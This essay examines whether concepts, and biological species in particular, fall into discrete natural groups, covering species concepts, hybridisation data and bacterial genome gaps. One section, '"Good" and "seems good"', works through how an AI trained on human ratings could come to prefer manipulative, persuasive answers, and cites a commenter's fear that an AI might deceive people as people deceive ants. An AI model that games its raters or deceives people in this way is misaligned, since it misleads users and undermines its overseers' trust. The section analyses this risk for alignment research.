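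To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a game on a six-by-six board of pixels, which start in a random pattern of black and white. An agent can move a cursor and flip the colour of the pixel under it. It scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it could store a separate rule for every pixel, but if its program has to be short, it will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An identical agent that scored points for a white rim and a black central square would need "rim" and "centre" instead.

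The essay concludes that systems must have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals before we can expect them to share abstractions. With so many conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical abstractions.

Wentworth accepts only the condition about surroundings. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts for them as their abilities grew. He expects even minds with different goals and limits to converge, provided that their tasks call for general-purpose abilities and they acquire those abilities. If such minds did not converge, he would count this as evidence against the hypothesis.

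His reason is that a general-purpose mind often learns its immediate goals late. A player who doesn't find out how to win a game until halfway through does best to learn about whatever would help with many possible goals.

The pixel game is a poor test of this argument because its starting pattern is random. No pixel carries information about any other, so there is nothing for a natural abstraction to summarise. One commenter proposed putting both agents on the same board. Each would then have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves, so "rim" and "top half" would be useful to both.

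Yet this also makes the agents' goals part of the world, and goals can differ slightly. On a board with 1,000 rows, one agent's scoring rule might change at row 500 and another's at row 501. Their concepts of "top half" would differ by one row, and an observer who wanted to predict both agents perfectly would need both.

The essay also reports a compromise suggested by the researcher Alex Altair, in which small changes in a mind's goals would change its abstractions only slightly, and large changes in its abstractions would require vastly different goals. This would explain why similar minds understand each other, but it fits a continuum better than a discrete set. If natural concepts were discrete, a small change in goals would usually leave a concept unchanged and occasionally switch the mind to a different one.

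Concepts that depend on human purposes are the hardest cases for the hypothesis, and its supporters have studied them least. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning repeatedly to gases and dogs and very rarely discussing concepts like "friendship" or "goodness". A commenter there doubts that even "chair" is natural, because stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats may share little except that one person can sit on them. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell still plan to study abstraction by checking their mathematics against many ordinary physical systems.

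### Choices in physics

Even a gas may not have a single natural description. Wentworth argues that even someone who cares only about the position of one molecule cannot predict where it will be much later any better from measurements of ordinary precision than from the pressure, temperature and volume, because the molecules move chaotically. But he accepts that this depends on what the observer can measure, and that observers with different senses could have different best summaries. He expects capable minds to reduce the difference by building instruments, as people did with thermal cameras.

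Some critics go further and argue that physicists have to make choices that the laws of physics do not settle. Their main example is entropy, which Ludwig Boltzmann related to the number *W* of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale:

*S* = *k* log *W*

In classical physics, positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, a physicist divides the possible states into small cells and counts the cells. The laws of motion do not fix the size of the cells.

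The choice of cell size matters little. Halving the volume of every cell doubles *W* for every large-scale state, which adds *k* log 2 to every entropy and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The choice of which large-scale properties to track matters more, because it determines which arrangements count as looking the same. But under the theory of natural latents, some choices are better than others, since temperature approximately meets the conditions of mediation and redundancy and most alternatives do not.

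The same critics note that physicists use different theories at different scales, and that these theories do not always join smoothly. The ray theory of light, for instance, predicts infinite brightness where rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. To describe the light there, physicists need ideas from both the ray theory and the wave theory. This suggests that minds working at different scales might use different sets of concepts. That possibility challenges universal convergence, but the concepts within each set could still be discrete.

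It also means that agreement between people and today's AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that language models have mostly observed text that people wrote, not the physical world. The essay leaves open how much the world determines the way minds divide information among concepts, such as whether they group an orange with balls or with fruit.

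### "Good" and "seems good"

If concepts have close rivals, an AI could learn one that matches its designers' concept in every case they check but differs in cases they never considered. Honesty is a likely example. Commenters on *A Test Suite for Concepts* discussed whether it is dishonest to set out poisoned bait that ants will carry home as food, or to ambush an enemy in war. One concept of honesty might forbid causing any false belief, while another might forbid only false communication. Both rule out lying to a friend and luring enemies into a trap with a white flag, but only the first rules out the ambush. The commenter who brought up the ant example feared that a far more capable AI might see deceiving people the way people see deceiving ants.

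A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay argued that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, so is "seems superficially good but is actually bad", and an AI's concept might combine the two in any number of ways. This problem resembles the blends of speed and temperature.

To see how it could arise, suppose that people train an AI by rating its answers. Let *g* be how good an answer really is and *s* how good it seems to the rater. The AI learns to score answers by a blend of the two:

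score = (1 − *w*)*g* + *ws*

A *w* of 0 means that the AI has learned "good", and a *w* of 1 means that it has learned "seems good". Most ordinary answers are about as good as they seem, so *g* is close to *s* and every value of *w* gives nearly the same score. Only misleading answers can reveal *w*, and raters are most likely to misjudge those. If the raters go entirely by appearances, their ratings will favour a *w* of 1.

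Now suppose the raters catch most misleading answers, and training brings *w* down to 0.1. An honest answer with *g* = *s* = 5 scores 5. A manipulative answer that is worthless but extremely persuasive, with *g* = 0 and *s* = 100, scores 10, so the AI prefers it.

Such answers could be rare in testing but common in use. Suppose one possible answer in 1,000 is manipulative in this way and the rest are honest answers that score about 5. An AI that gives the first answer it generates will give a manipulative one 0.1% of the time. An AI that generates 1,000 answers and gives the one with the highest score will generate at least one manipulative answer about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000), and it will give a manipulative answer whenever it does, because those score highest.

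"Good" and "seems good" are not close rivals in Wentworth's sense, since they differ completely on manipulative answers. They look close only to someone who checks just ordinary cases, so this danger would exist even if natural concepts formed a discrete set. It would be easier to deal with if an AI could learn only "good" or "seems good", because a few misleading answers that people had checked carefully would show which it had learned. If every blend is equally natural, designers have to estimate *w*, and even a small remaining error can matter when the AI searches through many options.

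The same commenter guessed that the outcome depends on how strongly a network already represents each concept. During training, the change to a connection is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds into it, so the network should learn to rely on a strongly represented concept faster. If "good" is represented much more strongly than "seems good", a network might learn "good" even from imperfect ratings. The commenter expected this kind of problem to be easy to solve for "diamond" and much harder for "human values".

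The precision designers need also depends on what they want the AI to do. A commenter on *Take 4* thought that natural abstractions might be enough for an AI that carries out a single technical task and then shuts down. Such an AI would need a good concept of a harmful side effect but not a complete concept of human values.

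## The view that kinds are clusters with blurred edges and may overlap

Buckner treats a smooth series of intermediates as a reason to doubt that a category is a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Many philosophers of biology disagree, and think a kind can be real even if its edges are blurred and other kinds cut across it. In their view, people expect otherwise because their idea of a kind comes from chemistry.

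### Why elements have essences and species do not

The older view, essentialism, holds that all the members of a kind, and nothing else, share an essence, an inner property that makes them members and explains their other typical features. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived this idea in the 1970s through their work on how words refer. They argued that even before people knew about atoms, the word "gold" referred to whatever has the same underlying structure as the familiar samples. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, notes that Putnam left it to scientists to discover what that structure is. Brian Ellis later built a philosophy of science on essences. He required kinds to be categorically distinct, so if one group of things shades into another, any line between them is one that people have drawn.

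Chemical elements meet this demand. In *Natural Kinds in Evolution and Systematics*, Brigandt gives the example of oxygen, whose atomic structure explains its physical and chemical properties. An atom with eight protons is oxygen, one with nine is fluorine, and no atom falls between them. The elements therefore have gaps between them, and their membership is sharp. No atom belongs to two elements, and nobody can create a close rival to "oxygen" by moving its boundary slightly. The elements are discrete in all four senses, so it is easy to assume that the four always go together.

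No internal feature defines a species the way proton count defines a chemical element. Brigandt points out that even if every member of a species has some gene or bodily feature today, their descendants may lose it and still belong to the species. In *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, Wilson, Barker and Brigandt think this variation, more than blurred boundaries, is the main problem for essentialism. A zoologist can't learn what matters about all tigers by studying one, as a physicist can with electrons. The differences between tigers affect which of them survive and breed, so a theory that ignored those differences would leave out natural selection.

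Michael Ghiselin and David Hull concluded that a species is a single historical thing, not a kind, and that organisms are its parts, much as cells are parts of a body. Wilson and colleagues object that tigers in distant forests don't interact as the cells of a body do, and only respond in similar ways to similar conditions. Brigandt thinks that both descriptions can be true, and that biologists may find one more useful for classifying organisms and the other for studying how a species changes. Under either description, biologists still need to know which organisms belong to a species.

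### Property clusters

Richard Boyd proposed a looser account of kinds in 1988, as part of a defence of moral realism. He described a kind as a property cluster, a group of traits that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Most members have most of the traits, but no single trait is required. The mechanism distinguishes a kind from an arbitrary list and explains why we can learn about unfamiliar members by studying familiar ones. The clustering argument for discrete concepts needs only a pattern in the data, whereas Boyd's account also requires a cause.

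A Scottish wildcat, for example, typically has a blunt tail tip, thick stripes on the nape and certain genetic variants. Wilson and colleagues describe several mechanisms that can make a species' traits occur together, and all of them plausibly apply to wildcats. Wildcats inherit these traits from common ancestors and spread the same genes by interbreeding. They live in similar surroundings, so natural selection favours similar bodies. They also develop in the same way, which limits the forms a kitten can take. Wilson and colleagues would count the coat markings as surface properties, which help identify a wildcat but occur together because of more basic properties, such as ancestry and the ability to interbreed.

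When wildcats began to mate with domestic cats, one of these mechanisms weakened and the traits occurred together less reliably, so a cat could have the coat of a wildcat but the DNA of a hybrid. An essentialist must say that such a cat either has the essence of a wildcat or lacks it. On Boyd's account, there may be no fact about whether it is a wildcat, and we should expect more such cases as the mechanism gets weaker.

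Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen objected that an account based on similarity cannot handle species whose members differ in regular ways, as peacocks and peahens do. Brigandt answers that a cluster can include conditional traits, such as having a long train if male. Another critic argued that a cluster held steady by mechanisms could not evolve. Brigandt replies that gene flow keeps the members of a species alike at any one time but also spreads new traits between populations, so the species can change as a unit.

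A harder objection is that the account does not specify which traits and mechanisms count. Wilson and colleagues imagine a kind whose cluster has ten properties, *a* to *j*. One organism has *a*, *c*, *e* and *g*, and another has *b*, *d*, *f* and *h*. Both could be members even though they share none of the ten properties. A third organism, with *g*, *h*, *i* and *j*, shares one property with each of them but might belong to a different kind. Counting shared properties therefore cannot determine which organisms belong to the kind.

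Wilson and colleagues reply that biologists have to answer this question by finding out how the properties depend on one another. In many species, for instance, interbreeding spreads similar genes, and similar genes help animals to recognise mates and produce fertile young. Losing a property that supports many others matters more than losing an isolated one. The most important mechanism may differ from species to species, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that no general rule exists.

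This reply works when all the mechanisms unite the same organisms. But if gene flow unites one group and natural selection another, biologists could measure both mechanisms perfectly and still not know which group to call the species.

### Three ways to divide the same organisms

The main species concepts use different criteria in such cases. The interbreeding concept uses gene flow, whereas Leigh Van Valen's ecological concept groups organisms that share an adaptive zone, roughly a way of living in a particular environment. Phylogenetic concepts use shared ancestry. In one common version, a species is the smallest complete branch of the tree of life (an ancestor and all its descendants) that biologists think worth naming.

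Barker gives two examples in which gene flow and ecology support different classifications. In 1969 Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven argued that Californian populations of the butterfly *Euphydryas editha* exchanged very few genes, although they had similar traits and seemed to face similar natural selection. Alan Templeton described poplars and cottonwoods as exchanging many genes despite having different traits and facing different selection. An ecological concept would put the butterfly populations in one species and split the trees, while a rule that requires actual gene flow would do the opposite.

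Species defined by ancestry can overlap with species defined by interbreeding. Suppose two neighbouring mainland populations of birds, A and B, interbreed. Some birds from B colonise an island and become population C, which eventually can no longer breed with the mainland birds. Under the interbreeding concept, A and B form one species and C another. But C descends from B, so the group A + B leaves out some descendants of its common ancestor and is not a complete branch. A biologist who insists on complete branches might instead recognise A as one species and B + C as another. The groups A + B and B + C overlap because both include B.

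The biologist could also name A, B and C as three species. Each would fall entirely within one interbreeding group, so the two classifications would differ only in how finely they divided the birds.

### How the choice changes the count

*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) compares classifications of the same groups of organisms under phylogenetic and other species concepts. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48% more species. Each species had a smaller population and range on average, so the choice of concept can change how many species appear to be endangered.

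The difference may be larger for birds. In *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?* (2016), Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 species from a traditional list of 9,159. They searched museum specimens for populations with distinct features, such as a different plumage pattern, and counted each such population as a phylogenetic species. They found an average of 1.97 phylogenetic species per traditional species, which implies about 18,000 species worldwide. Genetic studies of 437 traditional species gave an average of 2.4, though the researchers may have chosen birds they expected to vary.

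Yet 59% of the 200 traditional species contained only one phylogenetic species, so the two concepts gave the same result for most of the sample. In the other cases, the method divided a traditional species into parts. The doubled count therefore shows that two useful concepts can differ in their level of detail, and is not evidence of overlapping groups.

Even people who maintain traditional species lists have often disagreed. AviList (2025), a unified list of the world's birds, replaces or will replace several competing lists. Its first version, launched in June 2025, contains 11,131 species. Its committee assessed more than 1,200 conflicts between three earlier lists, including whether the rufous-capped and chestnut-capped warblers are separate species (it decided that they are). eBird (2025) reports that the bird-recording project's 2025 update added 40 species by splitting and removed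 18 by merging, which brought it nearly into line with AviList. A shared list makes communication easier, but because a committee settled the differences, it is weak evidence that independent classifiers would converge.

Zoologists still have to choose how to classify giraffes, even as evidence accumulates. They long treated giraffes as one species with nine subspecies. In August 2025 a specialist group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) recognised four species: the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. IUCN's *An evaluation of the taxonomic status of giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* combines evidence from bodily traits, genetic divergence and geography. Kargopoulos, Marugán-Lobón and colleagues (2024), in *Heads up*, found differences between the skulls of the four groups and argued that several species concepts support the division.

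The groups have also stayed largely separate where they meet. Coimbra, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic analysis reveals limited hybridization among three giraffe species in Kenya*, analysed the genomes of 128 wild giraffes from three of the four groups. Thirteen reticulated giraffes had some ancestry from the Nubian giraffe, a northern subspecies, probably from interbreeding long ago. The team found no statistically significant gene flow between the groups today.

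Other researchers count different numbers of giraffe species. Petzold and Hassanin (2020), in *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, applied several statistical methods to the available giraffe DNA and got anything from two to six species. Fred Bercovitch, a conservation scientist, told The New York Times (2025) that he would recognise eight. The population geneticist Rasmus Heller told the newspaper that the data could support either dividing giraffes into species or not dividing them, and noted that reticulated giraffes get about half their ancestry from northern giraffes and half from southern ones. In November 2025 the IUCN's own Red List of threatened species still treated giraffes as a single species, according to CMS (2025), a report for the Convention on Migratory Species.

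The schemes with one, four and eight giraffe species mostly nest within one another, because they divide the same family tree, some more finely than others. The mixed ancestry of reticulated giraffes is harder to fit into any nested scheme, since it connects them equally to two other groups.

### Three responses to the disagreement

de Queiroz (2005), in *Different species problems and their resolution*, argues that biologists already agree on what species are. In his view, all modern species concepts describe separately evolving lineages, where a lineage is a set of connected populations extended through time. The concepts conflict because each adds a further requirement, and lineages meet these requirements at different times.

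Suppose a river divides a population of lizards. The two halves might differ in colour after 10,000 generations, eat different prey after 50,000, and lose the ability to interbreed after 200,000. Biologists who used different changes to tell species apart would disagree about the number of species between generations 10,000 and 200,000, but agree before and after. De Queiroz would recognise two species as soon as the halves were evolving separately, and would treat the three changes as evidence of separation rather than as requirements.

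In *Mystery of Mysteries*, Ereshefsky answers that many of the disagreements are not about timing. Biologists who define species by interbreeding think that asexual organisms never form species, however long their lineages have been separate. He also objects that de Queiroz needs the rival concepts to decide when one lineage has become two. A population that is reproductively isolated but lives just as its parent population does is a new lineage under the interbreeding concept but not under the ecological one.

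Conix (2022), in *Consensus and a Unified Species Paradigm*, suggests that de Queiroz's framework resolves the species problem without solving it, because biologists who accept that species are separate lineages can test whether particular populations evolve independently without first agreeing on a fuller definition. This helps explain why some biologists report a consensus even though, as Conix notes, a 2017 survey found that biologists still preferred many different species concepts.

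Ereshefsky holds, as he thinks Darwin did, that particular species are real but the general category of species is not. He accepts a scientific category only if most of its members share a feature that helps explain what they are like and distinguishes them from members of other categories. Interbreeding fails this test if most life is asexual, as many biologists believe. Being a complete branch of the evolutionary tree fails for microbes that pass genes between branches. Every species is a lineage, but so are genera and families. A biologist can therefore believe that wildcats and northern giraffes are real without believing that they belong to a natural category that excludes subspecies and genera.

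Barker thinks de Queiroz and Ereshefsky both settled the question too early. He proposes plotting many groups of populations on a graph whose axes measure how strongly gene flow, similar traits and shared natural selection reinforce one another over time. If species formed a dense patch, well away from genera and families, the general category of species might still be natural, even with a blurred edge. Barker first proposed this in 2019, and in 2022 he still described it as untested except through new interpretations of old data.

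John Dupré goes further than Ereshefsky in accepting different classifications. In his view, which he calls promiscuous realism, organisms have many real similarities and differences, and people with different purposes can correctly classify by different ones. One of his examples is the lily family, in which botanists used to include onions and garlic. A botanist of that time had good reason to group garlic with tulips, as a cook does to group it with ginger. The two groups overlap because both contain garlic, but neither contains the other. Dupré does not consider the botanist's classification automatically more real than the cook's.

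Magnus defends a more restrictive view than promiscuous realism, which can seem to make almost any grouping natural. In his view, a category is a natural kind for a field of study only if scientists in that field cannot succeed without it. For example, he says scientists can describe a pig as made of molecules, cells or metabolic systems. None of these descriptions is more natural than the others, but each has to help explain and predict what happens. Categories can still overlap under this condition, but useless groupings do not count as natural.

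### Several concepts under one word

Overlap does little to undermine the natural abstraction hypothesis, because even in physics, well-separated concepts can cut across one another without one being a slight variation of the other. Carbon-14 has the same number of protons as carbon-12, but the same total number of protons and neutrons as nitrogen-14. Chemists need to group atoms by proton number to predict how they bond. Physicists group them by the total to follow a form of radioactive decay in which an atom becomes a different element but keeps the same total.

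Rival species concepts are a more direct problem for separation. If they classify most organisms the same way and are equally useful, two biologists could learn slightly different concepts of species from the same examples. A student who saw only the 59% of birds on which Barrowclough and colleagues' two concepts agree could not tell which concept a teacher was using.

The best reply is that these are several different concepts sharing one word, as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. Each helps to answer different questions. To predict where a new gene will spread, a biologist needs to know which populations interbreed. Knowing how populations live is more useful for predicting which will suffer in a drought, and knowing an unexamined animal's ancestry helps in guessing which inherited traits it has. *Does biogeography need species* similarly argues that "species" means one thing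 in a local community and another in a worldwide inventory. On this reply, the student has yet to find out which of several distinct concepts the teacher means, rather than having learned one blurred concept of species.

The theory of condensation supports this reply to some extent. If some questions depend only on gene flow and others only on ecology, a learner does better storing the two separately than combining them into a single score. The poplars and butterflies suggest that gene flow and ecology can group organisms differently often enough to make this worthwhile.

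But the reply still leaves competing versions of each concept that differ only slightly. The interbreeding concept requires isolation, which comes in degrees. One biologist might tolerate one mixed mating in 1,000, while another might tolerate one in 900. Their concepts would be almost identical, and neither would be better for predicting how genes spread. They could predict that from the rate of gene flow, without a cutoff. A cutoff would add little if pairs of populations exchanged genes at every possible rate. If nearly all pairs exchanged genes either freely or almost never, the exact cutoff would hardly matter.

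## Whether living things fall into separate groups, and what keeps them apart

Biologists disagree about how many pairs of populations interbreed, but not freely. Some think such pairs are exceptions and that most living things fall into separate groups. Others expect to find these pairs everywhere, and think the groups look more separate than they are because people like categories.

### The case for separate groups

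Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist and co-author of *Speciation*, argues in *More on species. Part 1* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011) that living things fall into separate groups. He writes that the birds, insects, mammals and most of the plants in a single patch of forest fall into a limited number of kinds that anyone can recognise. Blackbirds do not blur into starlings, or starlings into sparrows, and a field guide would be useless if they did. Coyne defends the interbreeding definition of species because he thinks it is the only one that helps explain this pattern.

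Coyne takes the problem from Dobzhansky, who set it out at the start of a book in 1937. Dobzhansky wrote that if we gathered as many living individuals as we could, their variation would form many clusters, "intermediates between which are absent or at least rare", rather than one continuous distribution. House cats and lions were among his examples, since no series of living animals connects them. Dobzhansky thought that genera and larger groups were discrete too. Coyne disagrees, and considers species more discrete than any of the groups above them.

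Mayr argued that populations that live in different places and blend where they meet, the most obvious counterexamples to his view, belong to the same species. Nineteenth-century naturalists had often called such populations separate species and taken the blending as evidence that species grade into one another. Once zoologists treated the populations as subspecies of a single widespread species, that species seemed to have "bridgeless gaps" around it. According to Mallet (2008), in *Hybridization, ecological races and the nature of species*, Mayr also thought hybrids between true species were unusual and blamed most of them on human changes to the environment.

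### The case for a continuum

Darwin accepted that there are gaps between species, which he called "tolerably well-defined objects". But he thought a species is only a variety whose links to its relatives have died out, so naturalists should be able to find every stage between a slight variety and a full species.

Mallet argues that genetic evidence supports Darwin's view that species are not a special level of organisation. If they were, reproductive isolation should jump at the species boundary. He compiled measurements of how readily different forms mate or exchange genes, and how well their hybrids survive, in bacteria, yeasts, starfish, butterflies, flies, frogs and birds. Compatibility declined as genetic differences grew, with much scatter but no sudden drop. Many pairs that biologists classify as separate species have stayed partly compatible for millions of years.

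He also describes ecological races, which live in the same area and differ genetically but still exchange genes. In the eastern North Pacific, for example, one type of killer whale eats mostly fish and another eats mammals such as seals. The two types swim in separate pods and have different calls, yet they share much of their genetic variation.

At the other end of the continuum, many accepted species hybridise in the wild. Mallet reports that about 25% of Britain's native vascular plant species, 16% of European butterfly species, 9% of the world's bird species and 6% of European mammal species do so, though individual hybrids are much rarer. He suggests treating two forms that live together as separate species if they hybridise at a rate below about 1% per generation. Accepted species usually hybridise at a rate of 0.1% or less, but he points out that this is unsurprising because many definitions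 of species require hybrids to be rare.

The geneticist Jody Hey traces much of the species problem to the people doing the classifying. *Species as units of generalization in biological science* (Reydon, 2005) quotes Hey, who blames "two conflicting motivations": the drive to create categories and the more recent wish to understand evolutionary groups. Populations that evolve together need not have the clear edges that people want from a category, so no list of names can fully satisfy both motives. Reydon thinks this conflict is only a symptom, and that the underlying cause is that biologists use the word "species" for four different things, including groups that evolve as units and branches of the evolutionary tree.

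### Where the two sides agree

Both sides expect to find gaps among the organisms in one place, and Mallet's own test for species depends on them. A biologist samples the animals at a single place and time and compares them at many independently inherited genes. Two peaks in the results with few animals in between indicate two species, while a single peak indicates one.

The test uses many genes because a gap in one trait can mislead. As Mallet and colleagues explain, females of some swallowtail butterflies come in several forms, each mimicking a different foul-tasting butterfly. Sorting them by wing pattern would produce clear groups, but the wing-pattern genes occur in random combinations with the butterflies' other genes, as expected in a single interbreeding population.

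The two sides disagree more about whether the species level is special and how far local gaps extend. Barn owls look much the same almost everywhere, so a birdwatcher can use the same concept on different continents. Mallards and their relatives, by contrast, have diverged into about 18 forms around the world. Authorities recognise about ten species among them, but Mallet and colleagues think five or 15 would be just as reasonable.

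### Gaps left by extinct ancestors

Gaps are also harder to find if we include dead ancestors. In an essay for the website Edge, Richard Dawkins describes the chain of individuals that links a living human to a living chimpanzee, running back through human ancestors to the last shared one and then forward to the chimpanzee. Every individual in the chain belonged to the same species as its parents and children. If all of them had survived, we would have no obvious place to divide humans from chimpanzees. Separate names work only because we look at the present, when the intermediates are missing.

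A reader made a similar point under Coyne's post, accepting that species blur together over time but suggesting looking for discrete forms among fossils from a single place and period.

Dawkins's argument shows that whether there is a gap depends on which individuals we count. The gap between living humans and chimpanzees is still real, and any observer who studied only living animals would find it. A complete set of ancestors might also contain clusters, because evolution need not proceed at a steady pace. Suppose a lineage stayed almost the same for a million years, changed quickly over 10,000 years, and then stayed almost the same for another million. If its population size stayed constant, only about one individual in 200 would have lived during the change. The lineage would then form two dense groups connected by a relatively small number of intermediates, with no gap between them.

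### How often plants and animals form clusters

People might see groups in nature because human brains look for them, so field guides are weak evidence that the groups exist. For *The nature of plant species* (2006), Rieseberg, Wood and Baack therefore collected 218 studies in which taxonomists had measured many features of plants or animals from several populations of each species and used statistics to find groups. They counted the clusters that did not overlap and checked whether each named species matched one.

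Discrete clusters appeared in 83% of the 30 plant genera and 88% of the nine animal genera that had at least five species in the data. But only about 53% of named plant species and 52% of named animal species matched a single cluster. In most mismatches, taxonomists had given several names to one cluster. The results support Coyne's claim that gaps are common, but they also give a reason to distrust the species names.

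Some of these studies were probably done because the organisms were hard to classify. Groups of plants that produce seeds without sex, such as dandelions and blackberries, made up 13% of the plant studies but would have made up less than 1% if taxonomists had chosen genera at random. *An integrative genomic and phenomic analysis to investigate the nature of plant species in Escallonia* raises a different objection, that Rieseberg and colleagues started from the named species and so assumed that species existed. This assumption mainly affects the comparison with names, but it could also affect the count of clusters if collectors looking for typical members of each species passed over the intermediates.

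Rieseberg and colleagues used breeding experiments to test whether the groups could interbreed. They calculated an index by dividing the success rate of crosses between species by the success rate of crosses within species. If crosses within a species succeed 90% of the time and crosses with a relative succeed 45% of the time, the index is 0.5. A species typically counted as reproductively independent if its index with every relative in the study was below about 0.8. Among 37 groups of plants with both kinds of data, 71% of the named species and 75% of the clusters met this standard.

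A larger survey covered 114 plant genera and 170 animal genera. About 70% of plant species passed, compared with 39% of animal species, although biologists had long thought that plant species interbreed more readily. However, the index doesn't measure barriers that act before mating, which are very important in animals. Two birds of different species may produce healthy chicks in an aviary but never court each other in the wild.

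### The range in which species status is unclear

DNA can reveal how much interbreeding happens in nature. In *Shedding Light on the Grey Zone of Speciation along a Continuum*, Roux, Fraïsse and colleagues (2016) studied 61 pairs of animal populations or species, from gorillas to earthworms. For each pair, they simulated DNA under 16 possible histories, some with continuing gene flow and some without, and looked for the histories that best reproduced the real DNA. They tested the method on 116,000 simulated cases with known answers, and it was right more than 99% of the time.

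They then compared the results with each pair's net divergence, the percentage of DNA letters that differ between the two groups after subtracting the variation within each group. They used only positions where a change leaves the protein the same.

| Net divergence | Pairs | Exchanging genes | Isolated | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
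| Above 2% | 27 | 0 | 23 | 4 |

The whole sample ran from 0.005% to about 31%, so the range of real uncertainty, which Roux and colleagues call the grey zone, was fairly narrow. We cannot infer from this how many animals fall in the grey zone, because the team used pairs for which genetic data were available, not a random sample of nature.

Species names did not always match the DNA evidence. Eastern and western gorillas are classified as two species but appear to exchange genes throughout the genome. Conversely, six pairs of populations that shared a species name were isolated, including northern and southern populations of a trumpet worm.

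In all seven pairs that were exchanging genes in the grey zone, some parts of the genome crossed between the groups more easily than others. This happens when a few genes harm hybrids. Natural selection removes those genes and their neighbours from the other population, while the rest of the genome passes through. In an extreme case, Mallet describes two forms of the African malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* as differing mainly in a few regions that together contain only 67 genes. To set a cutoff for gene flow in such pairs, a biologist must choose which part of the genome to measure as well as how much flow to allow. Each choice adds further versions of the interbreeding concept that are nearly identical.

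In 2025 Monnet, Postel and colleagues, in *Rapid establishment of species barriers in plants compared to animals*, applied the same method to 280 pairs of plants from 25 genera. They estimated that a pair becomes more likely to be isolated than to be exchanging genes at a divergence of about 0.3% in plants and 1.8% in animals. The difference remained when they used only one type of DNA sequencing, and when they took only one pair from each genus.

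In the commentary *植物基因流中断早于动物* ("Gene flow stops earlier in plants than in animals"), Brandvain (2025) notes that the earlier survey of breeding experiments had not allowed for how long the species had been diverging. The new comparison does allow for this, because it compares plants and animals at the same level of divergence. It may also explain why botanists came to expect hybrids. About 52% of the plant pairs that were exchanging genes had first been separated for a period, compared with about 20% of the animal pairs. Plants that have diverged in isolation may look different by the time they meet, which makes their hybrids easy to notice, while interbreeding between animals that look alike could go unnoticed.

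Plants and animals have different thresholds, so no single percentage of genetic difference marks the species boundary. Within each kingdom, though, most pairs well below the threshold exchange genes and most pairs well above it do not. Moving the threshold slightly would therefore reclassify only the pairs near it.

### Bacteria

Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so biologists can use them to ask whether gaps between groups exist without regular sex. In *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018) compared about 90,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms without a nucleus. For each pair of genomes, they estimated the average percentage of matching DNA letters in the genes both share.

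Jain and colleagues compared 8 billion pairs of genomes and found that only 17 million, or 0.21%, were between 83% and 95% similar. The distribution had a peak on either side of this range. They concluded that bacteria have clear species boundaries and that a 95% cutoff identifies them. Of the pairs above the cutoff, 93.1% had the same species name, and 98.5% of the pairs with the same name were above it.

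Murray, Gao and Wu (2021) replied in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species* that uneven sampling could have produced the two peaks. Researchers repeatedly sequence some bacteria that cause disease or are easy to grow. A hospital that sequenced 1,000 samples from one outbreak would add 499,500 pairs of nearly identical genomes to the comparison. The database contained more than 5,000 genomes of *Escherichia coli* alone.

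To test the idea, Murray and colleagues simulated a family tree of 3,000 genomes that branched at a constant rate, so that no level of similarity was special. As expected, the similarities between pairs of genomes formed only one peak, made up of distantly related pairs. They then gave just 30 of the genomes a very close relative, as if someone had sequenced the same strain twice, and a second peak appeared.

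The simulation also showed that a small percentage of intermediate pairs is poor evidence of a gap. Only 0.11% of the simulated pairs were between 83% and 95% similar, even though the simulation had no boundary. In any large family tree, nearly all pairs are distantly related because each member has very few close or moderately close relatives compared with distant ones.

Murray and colleagues then tested the 95% cutoff on 3,000 real genomes chosen for diversity, comparing each with its closest match. Only 83.3% of pairs above the cutoff shared a name, and only 73.4% of pairs that shared a name were above it. They accept that some bacteria form clusters, but reject a universal boundary at 95%.

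Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) replied in the same journal, and the argument has continued with a different kind of evidence. Researchers can sequence all the DNA in a water sample without first growing the bacteria, then match the fragments to a known genome. If the bacteria form a continuum, there should be plenty of fragments at every level of similarity. If they form a separate species, there should be many close matches, very few intermediate ones, and more from distant relatives.

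*Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* describes this second pattern in fragments from freshwater habitats on several continents. Murray and colleagues had said that a convincing test should recover rare strains and compare different types of environment. Matching fragments helps with rare strains, but all the samples came from fresh water. Similar comparisons of distant ocean samples had suggested a more continuous pattern. *Microbial species and intraspecies units exist and are maintained by ecological cohesiveness* adds that bacteria with intermediate similarity exist but are generally scarcer than those in the clusters on either side and live in different ways.

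There may also be more than one gap. *An ANI gap within bacterial species that advances the definitions of intra-species units* analyses 18,123 complete genomes from 330 species. If pairs of genomes above 96% similarity had been evenly spread, about 642,000 would have been between 99.2% and 99.8% similar, but there were only 235,527. Repeated sequencing of the same strains could account for some of this, since it adds pairs just above the gap. *Sequence-discrete species for prokaryotes and other microbes* reports gaps in *E. coli* near 95% and 99.5%, and another between 97% and 98% that separates well-known subgroups. If these gaps are real, bacteria form clusters at several levels, and what biologists call species is one of those levels.

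### Four possible causes of gaps

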